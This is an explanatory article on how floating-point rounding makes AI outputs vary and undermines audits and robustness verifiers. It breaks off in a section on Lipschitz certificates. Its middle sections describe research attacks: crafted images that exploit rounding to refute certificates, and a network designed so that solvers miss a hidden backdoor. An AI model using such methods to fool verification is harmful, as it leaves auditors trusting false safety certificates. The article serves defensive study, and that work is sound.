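# Rounding error and numerical nondeterminism in AI audits and verification

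## Why the same model can compute different numbers

A neural network is defined as a mathematical function. It combines numbers that encode an image, a sentence or a sensor reading with a large set of fixed numbers, called weights, to produce scores. An image classifier produces one score per class, and a language model produces one per candidate token (a word or a piece of one). Nearly all of the computation is multiplication and addition. Computers do this arithmetic with a limited number of digits, so most intermediate results are slightly off. The size of the error depends on the number format, the order of the additions and the chip. Two machines with the same weights and input can therefore produce slightly different scores even when both are working correctly.

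Usually nobody notices these differences, but they become a problem when someone makes an exact claim about a model. An engineer may claim to have proved that no small change to an input, such as a few brighter pixels, can alter a classifier's answer, but such proofs often assume exact arithmetic, and the running system rounds. An evaluator may publish a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, and expect others to reproduce it with the same weights. A company may state that particular weights produced its customers' answers, and an auditor who repeats the computation then has to decide whether a mismatch comes from a swapped model or ordinary rounding.

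### Rounding and lost digits

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point, as in scientific notation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a decimal example with three significant digits. This format can represent 1230 exactly as 1.23 × 10³ and 23.4 exactly as 2.34 × 10¹. Their sum, 1253.4, needs five digits, so the computer rounds it to 1250 and loses the remaining 3.4.

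Processors do the same thing in binary. Mainstream machines follow the IEEE 754 standard, first adopted in 1985, under which a basic operation returns the representable number closest to the true result. If the true result is exactly halfway between two such numbers, the operation returns the one whose last binary digit is 0. The unit roundoff of a format is the largest relative error that one correctly rounded operation can introduce, leaving aside results too large or too close to zero for the format. For a format with p significant binary digits, it is 2⁻ᵖ. The digit counts below come from *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025), and the other columns follow from them.

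| Format | Significant binary digits | Unit roundoff | Gap between neighbouring numbers near 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 (double precision) | 53 | 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 10⁻¹³ |
| FP32 (single precision) | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00006 |
| FP16 (half precision) | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| BF16 | 8 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 0.004 | 4 |

FP16 and BF16 both store each number in 16 bits. FP16 is more precise, but its largest value is 65,504. BF16 reaches about 3.4 × 10³⁸, the same range as FP32, but the next number it can represent after 1,000 is 1,004. Language models often run in BF16.

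The trouble starts when a large number meets a small one. In double precision, from 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) upwards, neighbouring numbers are 2 apart. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 therefore falls exactly halfway between two of them, and the tie goes to 2⁵³. The 1 has disappeared. Whether that matters depends on what comes next:

- (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0
- (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

Every operation in both lines is correct under the standard. In the second line, the large numbers cancel before the 1 is added, so the 1 is not lost to rounding. Because each step rounds, (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ, which is called non-associativity.

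The order of addition can change the total even when there are only three numbers. NVIDIA's white paper *Floating Point and IEEE 754* (2026) adds three single-precision numbers close to 2, 1 and 8 and gets two totals that differ in the last digit, depending on which pair is added first. Any CPU or GPU that supports the format will reproduce both totals if it follows the same orders, so rounding itself isn't random. But a sum can have many possible totals. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose true sum is zero (1, 0.01, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰, with their negatives), added them in 10,000 shuffled orders, and got 102 different results, all of them tiny.

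For a sum of n numbers there is a standard worst-case bound on the error, roughly

(n − 1) × unit roundoff × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|).

The bound grows with the number of terms in the sum, and neural networks add thousands of terms at a time. It also scales with the magnitudes of the terms, so when large positive and negative terms cancel, the error can be large relative to the total.

### One product on two GPUs

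*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two FP16 vectors, (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001). Multiplying them means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The four products are 65504, 0.001, −65504 and 0.001, and their true sum is 0.002. An NVIDIA L40S returned 0, and an NVIDIA A100 returned 0.0020.

Suppose first that the machine multiplies exactly and adds in FP32. Near 65,504 the neighbouring FP32 numbers are about 0.004 apart, so adding 0.001 there changes nothing. The NVIDIA white paper describes two common ways to organise a four-term product, one running left to right and one working in pairs. Adding a third, in which the large terms meet first, gives three answers:

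- left to right: ((65504 + 0.001) − 65504) + 0.001 = 0.001
- in pairs: (65504 + 0.001) + (−65504 + 0.001) = 0
- large terms first: (65504 − 65504) + (0.001 + 0.001) = 0.002

But GPUs do most of their matrix work in special circuits that add differently (NVIDIA's are called tensor cores). According to Khattak and Mikaitis, who worked out the behaviour by feeding test inputs to the chips, a tensor core aligns a group of products to the one with the largest exponent, cuts off the bits that fall below the last place it keeps, and adds the rest exactly, so order within the group makes no difference. For FP16 inputs, the A100 and the L40S both group eight products with the running total and keep 24 binary places after the point. The largest product here is about 1.999 × 2¹⁵, so the last place kept is worth 2⁻⁹, or 0.00195. Each 0.001 is smaller than that, so both are cut off and the total is 0.

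This explains the L40S's result but not the A100's. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the two chips' units are identical for FP16, and the model of the A100's unit that Badash and colleagues reconstructed also gives 0 for these vectors, so the A100's 0.0020 must have come from something other than a difference between the two circuits. The most likely source is the kernel, the low-level program that carries out an operation on the chip. A kernel would return 0.002 if it put the two large products in one group and the small ones in the next, or if it bypassed the tensor cores and let the large terms cancel first.

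But a real difference in the circuits can produce almost the same figure. The newer H100 keeps 25 binary places, and on this product the last place is worth 2⁻¹⁰, just under 0.001. Each small term is therefore truncated to 2⁻¹⁰ rather than lost, and the total comes to 0.00195, which is 0.0020 when printed to four decimals. Someone who sees only the printed output cannot tell a change of chip from a change in the order of addition.

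### Where the differences come from

A model's output can change, even with the same weights and input, because of the number format, the order of the additions, the hardware's arithmetic, or a technique called atomic addition. Only atomic addition is strictly random, meaning that the same program can give different results when run twice on the same machine. The effects of the other three are identical down to the bit under the same conditions, but they look random because people rarely record those conditions.

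The best evidence for this is *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026). Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran language models repeatedly with the same GPU model, software versions, weight format, division of work among GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together). The outputs were bitwise reproducible (identical to the last bit), apart from a few cases that Cankaya traced to atomic additions. Separate A100 cards rented from two cloud companies also produced identical outputs. The tests covered two popular inference programs on NVIDIA chips and did not cover training.

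**Number format.** A single rounding in BF16 can introduce a relative error 65,536 times larger than one in FP32. When Cankaya compared setups, differences in precision and in the compression of the weights had the largest effect. In what Cankaya calls a rough hierarchy, these were followed by the software for attention (the step in which a language model draws on earlier tokens), the GPU model, and then a group of smaller factors that included batch size. Chips can also differ in how precisely they add numbers of the same format. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMA-Sim*, found that two NVIDIA generations keep only 13 binary places when adding products of 8-bit numbers, against 24 or 25 for 16-bit numbers, and that the next generation keeps 25 for the 8-bit products.

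**Reduction order.** A reduction adds many numbers into one sum, and the reduction order is the order and grouping of those additions. A GPU divides this work among many cores, and the best division depends on the shape of the problem. In an example from Thinking Machines, a matrix product has a result with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. Dividing the result into 128-by-128 tiles gives 64 jobs, which would leave 44 of an A100 GPU's 108 cores idle. To use those cores, a library may split each long sum into pieces, give the pieces to different cores and add the partial sums at the end. This changes the grouping of the additions and therefore the rounding.

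Batch size can change a model's results because it changes the shape of the matrices. Ordinary kernels are not batch-invariant, meaning that a request's result can depend on how many other requests share the batch. Thinking Machines multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669.25. The test adds 4,096 terms of up to a million each, most of which cancel, so the discrepancy is a little under one part in a million of the terms' combined size. Repeating either multiplication gives the same numbers as before.

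In Cankaya's tests, the number of requests in the batch and the length of the text affected the result, but the words in the other requests never did. With prompts above roughly 4,000 tokens, batch size no longer affected how the model processed the prompt, apparently because the library always used the same kernel. When the model was generating text, nearby batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes, but not always, gave identical outputs.

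A software update can also change the reduction order. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming toolkit, shifted the internal values of an unchanged model by 1 to 5 per cent on the same type of GPU, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing. A log that records only "A100, BF16" would not include the CUDA version.

**Hardware arithmetic.** IEEE 754 covers individual additions and multiplications but not the group additions inside matrix units. Xie and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, note that no other standard covers these either. They tested ten GPU architectures from NVIDIA and AMD and needed nine algorithms to describe them. For 16-bit inputs, NVIDIA's units went from 23 binary places to 24 and then 25 over successive generations. One AMD generation adds FP16 products in pairs, within groups of four, using ordinary FP32 additions. The next aligns products much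 as NVIDIA's units do, but it rounds down, towards minus infinity, when it adds the running total, which biases the errors in one direction. NVIDIA's units truncate towards zero at that step.

Some of this behaviour is hard to guess. Khattak and Mikaitis had NVIDIA's V100 add a product equal to 2.25 and two terms of 2⁻²³. The unit kept the small terms when the product was 1.5 × 1.5 but lost them when it was 1 × 2.25. It stores the two products with different exponents, and the exponent determines where it cuts off the low-order bits. Manufacturers publish little about this behaviour, and *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) starts from the same lack of documentation for AMD's chips. Researchers have responded by building software replicas of the units.

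Functions such as sines, exponentials and square roots are another source of differences. For most of them it is hard to guarantee the nearest representable answer, because the true value can lie so close to the midpoint between two neighbours that no fixed amount of extra precision is enough for every case. Most libraries instead keep the error within a stated bound, such as two units in the last digit for NVIDIA's double-precision sine. Two libraries can both stay within such a bound and still return different results. The white paper reports that one ordinary PC processor gave different values for the cosine of 5,992,555 when the program was compiled for 32-bit and 64-bit mode. Cankaya measured deviations of up to two units in the last digit in the GPU circuits that compute exponentials and reciprocals, and found that a given input always produced the same deviation.

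The compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can also merge a multiplication and the addition after it into one operation that rounds once instead of twice. NVIDIA gives a decimal example that computes x² − 1 for x = 1.0008 with five significant digits. Rounding twice gives 0.0016000 and the merged operation gives 0.0016006, which is closer to the exact value of 0.00160064, but both results comply with the standard.

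With **atomic additions**, many cores add their contributions to the same place in memory, each as it finishes. The hardware guarantees that every contribution is counted, but not the order in which they are added. The order depends on memory traffic, clock speed and temperature, so the same program on the same data can round differently each time. This is called run-to-run nondeterminism, and many engineers have assumed that it explains why language models give varying answers.

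Atomic additions, which can run in a different order on each run of a model, usually don't cause variation in inference. Thinking Machines point out that the computation from prompt to token scores typically contains none, and when they repeated one large BF16 matrix multiplication 1,000 times, they got the same bits each time. Cankaya found exceptions. A compressed version of Qwen 3 8B gave identical results with one kernel but varying results with another, whose source code contained atomic additions. Training is more likely to be affected because some common kernels for computing weight updates use atomic additions.

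The batch size on an online model's servers changes with the company's load, so the same question gets different arithmetic from one minute to the next. Thinking Machines identifies this as the main reason that served models give inconsistent answers. The server is deterministic given everything it received, but a customer sees only one request and can't tell this cause of variation from the others.

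### When a tiny error changes the answer

Most rounding differences don't change the final output, because the last step turns the system's scores into a choice. A classifier picks the highest-scoring class, and a language model using greedy decoding, its simplest mode, picks the highest-scoring token. Whether rounding can change the choice depends on the margin, the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. If no score moves by more than ε, a margin above 2ε guarantees the same choice, because the winner can fall by at most ε and the runner-up can rise by at most ε. With a smaller margin, the choice can flip.

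Take two tokens whose exact scores would be 20.07 and 20.05, a margin of 0.02. Suppose that the same request runs once alone and once in a batch of eight, and that rounding moves each score by up to 0.02:

| | Token A | Token B | Model emits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 20.07 | 20.05 | A |
| Request alone | 20.08 | 20.04 | A |
| Batch of eight | 20.05 | 20.06 | B |

The shifts are at most one part in a thousand, about a third of the error a single BF16 rounding can introduce in a number near 20. Scores of 20.07 and 20.05 translate into odds of about 50.5 to 49.5 between the two tokens, so they were nearly tied from the start, and even shifts this small changed the output.

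Small numerical differences can change the output of random sampling as well as greedy decoding. Many systems pick the next token at random in proportion to its probability. Fixing the seed of the random-number generator makes the draws repeatable but doesn't guarantee the same answer, because a draw near the boundary between two tokens' shares of the probability can select a different token when those shares shift slightly.

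In a classifier, a flip changes one label. In generated text, it can also change what follows, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. After the first flip, the two runs have different inputs, so their later scores would differ even without further rounding error. Longer answers also have more chances for a first flip. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping, independently of the rest, a 5,000-token answer would have less than a 1 per cent chance of containing no flips. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering are the worst affected. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changes in batch size and in the number and type of GPUs altered the length of one such model's responses by as much as 9,000 tokens, under greedy decoding in BF16.

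For inputs that arrive by chance, rounding differences probably rarely change an image classifier's decision, because it makes only one per input and usually by a wide margin. But a proof of robustness has to hold for every input in a region, including any that lie almost exactly on the boundary between two classes, and an attacker can search for those.

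## Exact robustness verifiers defeated by rounding

An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a neural network classify it differently. Attack programs search for such images, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that none exist. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that new attacks have often broken defences that had withstood earlier ones. A robustness verifier instead tries to prove that no adversarial example exists.

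The verifier MIPVerify is exact in principle. Given enough time, it either finds an adversarial example for an image or proves that there isn't one. Two research groups later made it certify images that did have adversarial examples. One group, at MIT, exploited rounding in the running network, and the other, at the University of Szeged, exploited rounding in the verifier.

### From robustness to a mixed-integer program

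Suppose a network assigns an image x to class t, and write fᵢ(x) for the score it gives to class i. The network is robust at x for a distance ε if

fₜ(x′) > fᵢ(x′)

for every other class i and every valid image x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so ε = 0.1 lets every pixel change by a tenth of the full range. Nobody can check these images one at a time. Even a 28-by-28-pixel image with 256 shades of grey has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ neighbours within that distance.

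A single number, the worst-case margin M(x), is enough to define the same property. The margin at an input is the score of class t minus the highest score of any other class, so it is negative when another class scores higher. M(x) is the smallest margin in the allowed region, and the network is robust at x exactly when M(x) is above zero.

An incomplete verifier calculates a lower bound on M(x). If the bound is positive, M(x) is positive too and the proof is done. If the bound is negative, the network may be vulnerable or the bound may be too low, and the verifier can't decide which. A complete verifier works with the exact set of scores that the region can produce, so it always reaches an answer given enough time, but it is usually much slower.

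MIPVerify translates the question into a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Fast general-purpose solvers exist for such programs. Most of a network already fits this form because its layers compute weighted sums. The main exception is the ReLU, y = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

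Suppose the verifier knows that z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. It adds an unknown a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u × a
- y ≤ z − l × (1 − a)

If a is 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0, and the second then requires z to be 0 or negative. If a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first then requires z to be 0 or positive. The inequalities therefore allow the same values of y and z as the ReLU.

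The verifier does this for every ReLU, limits each pixel to its allowed range, and adds the condition that some other class scores higher than t. The solver then looks for values that satisfy all these constraints. If it finds them, they include the pixels of an adversarial example. If it proves that no such values exist, it reports that the program is infeasible, which serves as the certificate.

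Each 0-or-1 unknown can double the number of cases, so MIPVerify first calculates bounds on the input to every ReLU. A ReLU whose input can't be positive always gives 0, and one whose input can't be negative leaves it unchanged, so neither needs an unknown. In one network for reading handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images, only about 121 of 4,804 ReLUs remained undecided for an average image. At ε = 0.1, MIPVerify took 3.52 seconds per image on average and settled every image in the test set. It found adversarial examples for 4.38 per cent of them, a figure called the adversarial error, and certified the rest. Before that, researchers knew only that the adversarial error was between 4.11 per cent, which a strong attack had reached, and 5.82 per cent, the best upper bound from an incomplete verifier.

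This reasoning assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, but both the solver and the network round. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which documents a widely used solver, notes that virtually all solvers of this kind use floating-point arithmetic with error tolerances, so they accept constraints that are violated by a tiny amount. MIPVerify used Gurobi, a commercial solver that works in double precision. The network usually runs in single precision (FP32), and the order of its additions depends on the software.

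### Images certified by a vanishing margin

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) considered an attacker who can't alter the network but can choose its input. The attacker wants an image that the verifier certifies as robust by only a very small margin. Jia and Rinard proved that such images exist for nearly any network.

Take any positive number E, however small. If a network is continuous, is robust at some image of class t, and doesn't assign every image to t, then there is an image x₀ with

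0 < M(x₀) < E.

The proof starts at the image where the network is robust, so M is positive, and moves gradually towards an image that the network puts in another class, where M is negative. M changes continuously along the way, so it takes every value in between, including those between 0 and E.

An exact verifier correctly certifies x₀ in real arithmetic, but the allowed region around x₀ contains an image x₁ at which class t wins by less than E. Jia and Rinard call x₀ a quasi-safe image and x₁ a quasi-adversarial image. If E is smaller than the rounding errors in the scores, the network may not rank t first when it runs on x₁ or on images right next to it.

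Their measurements show why a tiny random disturbance is often enough to change the result. They changed one pixel of an image by up to 10⁻⁶ and recorded the scores. No ReLU switched on or off, so in exact arithmetic the scores would have changed linearly. The computed scores varied irregularly, because even a minute change in the pixel alters the numbers that the computer rounds at every later step. For a pixel between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring FP32 numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a disturbance of 2 × 10⁻⁷ moves it by only about three steps. That barely affects the exact scores, but it produces a new set of rounding errors. An attacker who tries many such disturbances near x₁ gets many sets of errors and needs only one that puts another class ahead.

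Jia and Rinard first darkened a natural image until the verifier's result was about to change from "robust" to "not robust", and located the change to within 10⁻⁷ of the original brightness. They then ran the verifier repeatedly to test whether the margin could fall below a given threshold, and narrowed the threshold down to within 10⁻⁷. Each time the verifier reported that it could, it also returned an image as evidence, and the last of these images became x₁. Finally, they ran up to 1,000 rounds of random disturbances of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ on patches of x₁ and kept those that lowered the margin when the network was actually run. They also checked in double precision that the result was still within ε of x₀, so an error in measuring the distance can't explain the successes.

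They trained two small image classifiers to resist attack, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The distances were 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. From each collection they drew 32 test images that MIPVerify had certified. They ran each network with five different ways of computing its convolutions, the layers that slide a small filter across the image, in the software PyTorch. The attack succeeded in 82 of the resulting 320 cases.

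| How the network computed its convolutions | MNIST successes (of 32) | CIFAR-10 successes (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, as a matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch's default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, as a matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |
| Total | 16 of 160 | 66 of 160 |

The Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of the 82 successes. For a given collection, every row used the same weights, so the same certificate could be false for one way of running the network while the search found no counterexample for another.

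The attack failed in 238 cases because the search had not come close enough to a zero margin, so these failures don't show that the other certificates were true of the running network. Sometimes the verifier ran out of time. In other cases its arithmetic differed from the network's, so an image with almost no margin according to the verifier had a larger one in practice. The attack always worked in the 35 cases where the running network's margin at x₁ was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, and in 18 of them the network already misclassified x₁ before any random disturbance. The largest margin that the attack overcame was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. The largest in the experiment was 3.7, which is far too large for rounding error to overcome.

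These examples do little practical harm to someone using the classifier. Jia and Rinard refuted certificates for images they had darkened to the edge of what the verifier would accept, but did not refute the certificates for the original images. If they had darkened an image by another ten-millionth, the verifier would not have certified it. But a certificate covers every image in its region, so one exception makes it false, and an attacker could find such exceptions deliberately.

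The incomplete verifier CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the borderline, darkened versions, whereas MIPVerify certified all of both. CROWN's estimate of the worst-case margin is always somewhat too low, so when the true margin is close to zero, the estimate falls below zero and CROWN does not certify the image. This underestimate allows for uncertainty about the network's behaviour, but here it also happened to cover the rounding errors.

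This protection failed when Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves. It had two outputs, one from a ReLU and one fixed at 10⁻⁷. They set the ReLU's bias, the constant a neuron adds to its weighted sum, as high as possible without letting the ReLU switch on anywhere in the allowed region. In real arithmetic, the first output is therefore always 0 in that region, and the second is always larger. CROWN proved this and certified the network. When the network ran, rounding errors in the earlier layers could make the ReLU's input positive, and the random search found misclassified images for all five ways of running it.

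CROWN's calculation differed from the network's because, like many verifiers, it saves time by merging layers whose ReLUs are always on. The merged weights are equivalent in exact arithmetic but round differently. Jia and Rinard assume that the attacker designs the network, as could happen when an organisation uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from a supplier it doesn't trust.

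### A network that makes the solver miscalculate

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) also assumed an attacker who supplies the network, but their attack doesn't depend on a tiny margin. They designed a network that runs correctly but for which the verifier's result is badly wrong.

The network has one input, x, between 0 and 1. Three of its neurons matter here, with w a very large number and σ a number below −2:

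- A = max(0, x − 0.5)
- B = max(0, 1 + σA)
- C = max(0, wB − w + 1)

The network's two outputs are C and max(0, 1 − 2C), and the larger one decides the class. When x is 0.5 or less, A is 0 and B is 1, so C = w − w + 1 = 1 and the first class wins. When x is above 0.5, B drops below 1, and w is so large that even a slight drop makes wB − w very negative. C is then 0 and the second class wins. The boundary at 0.5 splits the inputs in half.

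The value of C depends on the order of addition. Zombori and colleagues have the running network add the bias of 1 last, so it computes (w − w) + 1 and gets 1, the exact answer. A solver that adds the 1 earlier computes (w + 1) − w. When w is above 2⁵³, double precision loses the 1, as in the earlier example, and the result is 0. The second class then appears to win for every input, so the solver reports that no adversarial example exists, and the verifier issues a certificate.

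To test this, they asked MIPVerify whether the network was robust at x = 0.75 within a distance of 1, which covers every valid input. It was not, because every input from 0 to 0.5 belongs to the other class. They tried 500 random values of σ between −15 and −2, each with 17 sizes of w from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰. They ran all 8,500 combinations with the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX and the open-source solver GLPK. All three reported that there was no adversarial example for any combination.

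The order in which a commercial solver adds numbers depends on heuristics that its makers usually keep secret. But a person submitting a network for verification can often decide how the network will run, because the verifier examines only its structure and weights. Zombori and colleagues conjecture that an attacker could exploit any fixed order of addition in a similar way.

These certificates are wrong about both the real-arithmetic model and the deployed network, and the error affects half of all possible inputs. In Jia and Rinard's attack on the trained networks, the counterexamples to the certificates lay within rounding distance of a boundary between classes.

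Zombori and colleagues then used the mechanism to add a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen signal, to a realistic classifier. This was the same MNIST network for which MIPVerify had measured an adversarial error of 4.38 per cent. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds one to its answer, so it reads a 3 as a 4. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, and the permitted change is 0.1, so an attacker can trigger the backdoor in any image. The correct adversarial error is therefore 100 per cent, but MIPVerify again reported 4.38 per cent.

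Ordinary attack programs, which offer no proof of robustness, did better because they test the running network rather than a model of it. One found adversarial examples for more than 30 per cent of the images and another for more than 90 per cent. But these programs aren't a reliable safeguard. When the researchers made the backdoor depend on a more complicated pattern, both programs' success rates fell below 3 per cent, matching their rates on the original network.

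In preliminary tests, three other verifiers also approved networks that they should have rejected. One of them, RefinePoly, combines a method designed to account for its own rounding error with an ordinary mixed-integer solver. It wrongly certified 33 of 980 images for the backdoored network. A fourth verifier, ReluVal, gave the right answer, but its software could handle only the small network. Programming mistakes may have caused some of the errors, since one verifier produced infinite and undefined values during its calculations.

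Verifiers can also give wrong answers when nobody is attacking them. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes a case from a 2023 international verification competition. The verifier Marabou reported proving every property in one set of problems, and no other entrant could find a counterexample. The organisers later traced unsound results to the way Marabou used an external solver, but rounding may or may not have been the cause.

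In a 2026 workshop paper, *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot tested five verifiers on nine problems from the competition's 2025 edition. They switched off the attack programs that most verifiers run before attempting a proof. Two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and the GPU version of PyRAT, then classified the same two networks as safe, although both had counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had made no errors on these problems in the competition, where its attacks were switched on. Tsao and Talbot plausibly attribute the errors to rounding, but their test doesn't rule out other bugs.

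### Possible repairs

The simplest idea is to leave a safety margin on the distance, for example by verifying a network for ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only for 0.09999. This would probably have ruled out the examples that Jia and Rinard found on their trained networks, because the margin of 0.00001 is 50 times the size of the random disturbances they applied to each pixel.

Jia and Rinard reject a safety margin as a guarantee because nobody has established how wrong a floating-point verifier can be, and therefore how large the margin must be. The error may also be much larger for some networks than for others. MIPVerify, for example, has returned undefined values for networks with some of their weights removed. Requiring a minimum gap between the scores doesn't help against a hostile designer either, who can multiply all the scores by any factor.

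MIPVerify certified the Szeged network at x = 0.75 for a distance of 1, but the true distance to the other class is 0.25, so the engineer would have had to discard three quarters of the certified distance. Certifiers based on how sensitive a network's scores are to its input have slack built into their method, but in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) reports false certificates from them too.

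Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. Neuron C works only because two enormous numbers cancel exactly, and this noise prevents that. With w = 2⁵⁴, each number changes by up to about 18 million, which is far more than the 1 that the solver used to lose. About half the time the remainder is negative, so C is always 0 and the backdoor never activates. Otherwise the remainder is large and positive, so the backdoor still works, but the solver no longer wrongly computes C as 0.

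The noise didn't affect normal performance. The original MNIST network kept its accuracy of 98.11 per cent and its adversarial error of 4.38 per cent. The researchers then tested noisy versions in which the hidden behaviour had survived. MIPVerify with Gurobi gave the correct answer for all the small networks, and for the MNIST network it exposed the backdoor on 98.3 per cent of the test images. With larger noise, it exposed the backdoor less often, on 91.03 per cent of the images at one part in a million and 75.85 per cent at one part in a thousand.

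An inspector could repeat the test with fresh noise or, more simply, approve only the noisy version for use. If the noise has disabled the backdoor in that version, the approval is still valid. But the defence's inventors acknowledge that it counters only one particular trick. It does not stop Jia and Rinard's search, which needs no special weights and works just as well on a network with noise added.

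Another approach is to use an exact solver, which avoids rounding by storing every number as a fraction of whole numbers. All floating-point weights are such fractions, so they convert without loss, and w + 1 − w equals 1 in any order. Giving the solver more digits than the network uses isn't sufficient, because, as Zombori and colleagues point out, an attacker could then design a network that relies on its own rounding error, which the more precise solver would miss.

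When Jia and Rinard considered exact solvers, they saw three obstacles:

- The solver would probably be too slow for the amount of arithmetic in a neural network.
- The verifier would also have to be exact when it prepares the problem, for instance when it calculates the bounds on each ReLU, and no existing verifier was.
- The result would apply only to a network that ran in exact arithmetic, which no deep-learning library they knew of offered.

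*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* has since introduced an exact solving mode for mixed-integer linear programs, with no error tolerances. To save time, it does much of the work in floating point, with errors it can bound, rather than in fractions. A verifier that used this mode and prepared its problems exactly would not lose the 1 in neuron C. But its proofs would still be about the real-arithmetic model, so Jia and Rinard's attack on the running network would remain possible.

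The bounded calculations in SCIP rely on directed rounding, and a whole verifier could be built on it too. For each result, the program keeps a lower limit that it always rounds down and an upper limit that it always rounds up, so the true value must lie between them. At 2⁵⁴, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 4 apart, so the program records 2⁵⁴ + 1 as lying between 2⁵⁴ and 2⁵⁴ + 4. Subtracting 2⁵⁴ leaves a range from 0 to 4. This range is too wide to show that the answer is 1, but it doesn't show that the answer is 0 either, so it can't justify the false certificate.

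Jia and Rinard consider this more practical than exact arithmetic. The same technique can cover the network as it runs if the verifier widens its limits to allow for the network's own rounding errors. The size of those errors depends on the implementation, so limits calculated for ordinary convolutions may be too narrow for the Winograd algorithm or for a chip that works in BF16. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend specifying which implementations each such verifier's results apply to.

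Some incomplete verifiers already keep rounded limits of this kind and can handle larger networks. Two recent tools combine an allowance for rounding with an exhaustive search, but their developers have tested them only on small problems. Yang, Chen and Yin (2024) present FMIPVerify in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*. It replaces the network with a model that allows for rounding errors, then passes that model to a mixed-integer solver. Murray notes that its evaluation used images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels.

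Tsao and Talbot built a solver called JET that applies directed rounding on a GPU. On their nine test problems, each involving a network with one hidden layer, JET made no errors but settled only two within the five-minute limit. In both cases it found a counterexample, so it didn't prove any network safe. PyRAT's CPU version, which also uses directed rounding, settled one problem correctly. Its GPU version, which doesn't, settled three and got two wrong. The GPU version runs on PyTorch, which doesn't let programs control the direction of rounding.

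Some researchers instead analyse the network's program code, using general tools that model each floating-point operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) systematically studies how well these tools work on neural networks. Its largest network has about 170,000 parameters. According to Murray, the tools solved few of the problems.

The remaining option is to change the network so that rounding can't affect it. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the weights to multiples of one fixed step and the values passed between layers to multiples of another. If both steps are 0.1, every product is a multiple of 0.01, and so is every sum of products. A computer that gets 3.4207 can then round to the nearest multiple and recover 3.42, the exact answer. This works whenever the accumulated error is less than half the product of the two steps, and every implementation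 then gives the same result regardless of the order of addition.

Networks that use only whole numbers achieve the same thing directly, as long as the numbers don't grow too large for the chip. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, show how to translate such networks into mixed-integer programs that match the chip's arithmetic bit for bit. This removes the gap between the encoded network and the running one that Jia and Rinard's search exploits. But an ordinary mixed-integer solver still rounds in its own calculations, so a guarantee would also require an exact solver or one that uses directed rounding.

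## Robustness certificates refuted despite a machine-checked proof

MIPVerify and similar tools are slow because they reason about a network neuron by neuron. A faster method calculates a limit on how quickly the network's scores can change as the image changes. If the winning score is far enough ahead, no small change to the image can alter the answer. This check is a short calculation, so it is practical to write a machine-checked proof that the program performing it is correct. Three researchers wrote such a program and proof in 2025. The proof is about a network that computes without rounding, and the following year one of the three, Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne, found that the program had issued false certificates.

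### The margin check

The limit on the rate of change is called a Lipschitz constant. Suppose a network assigns an image x to class t, and write m(x) for the lead of class t over some other class i. A number L is a Lipschitz constant for this lead if, for any two images x and x′,

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖.

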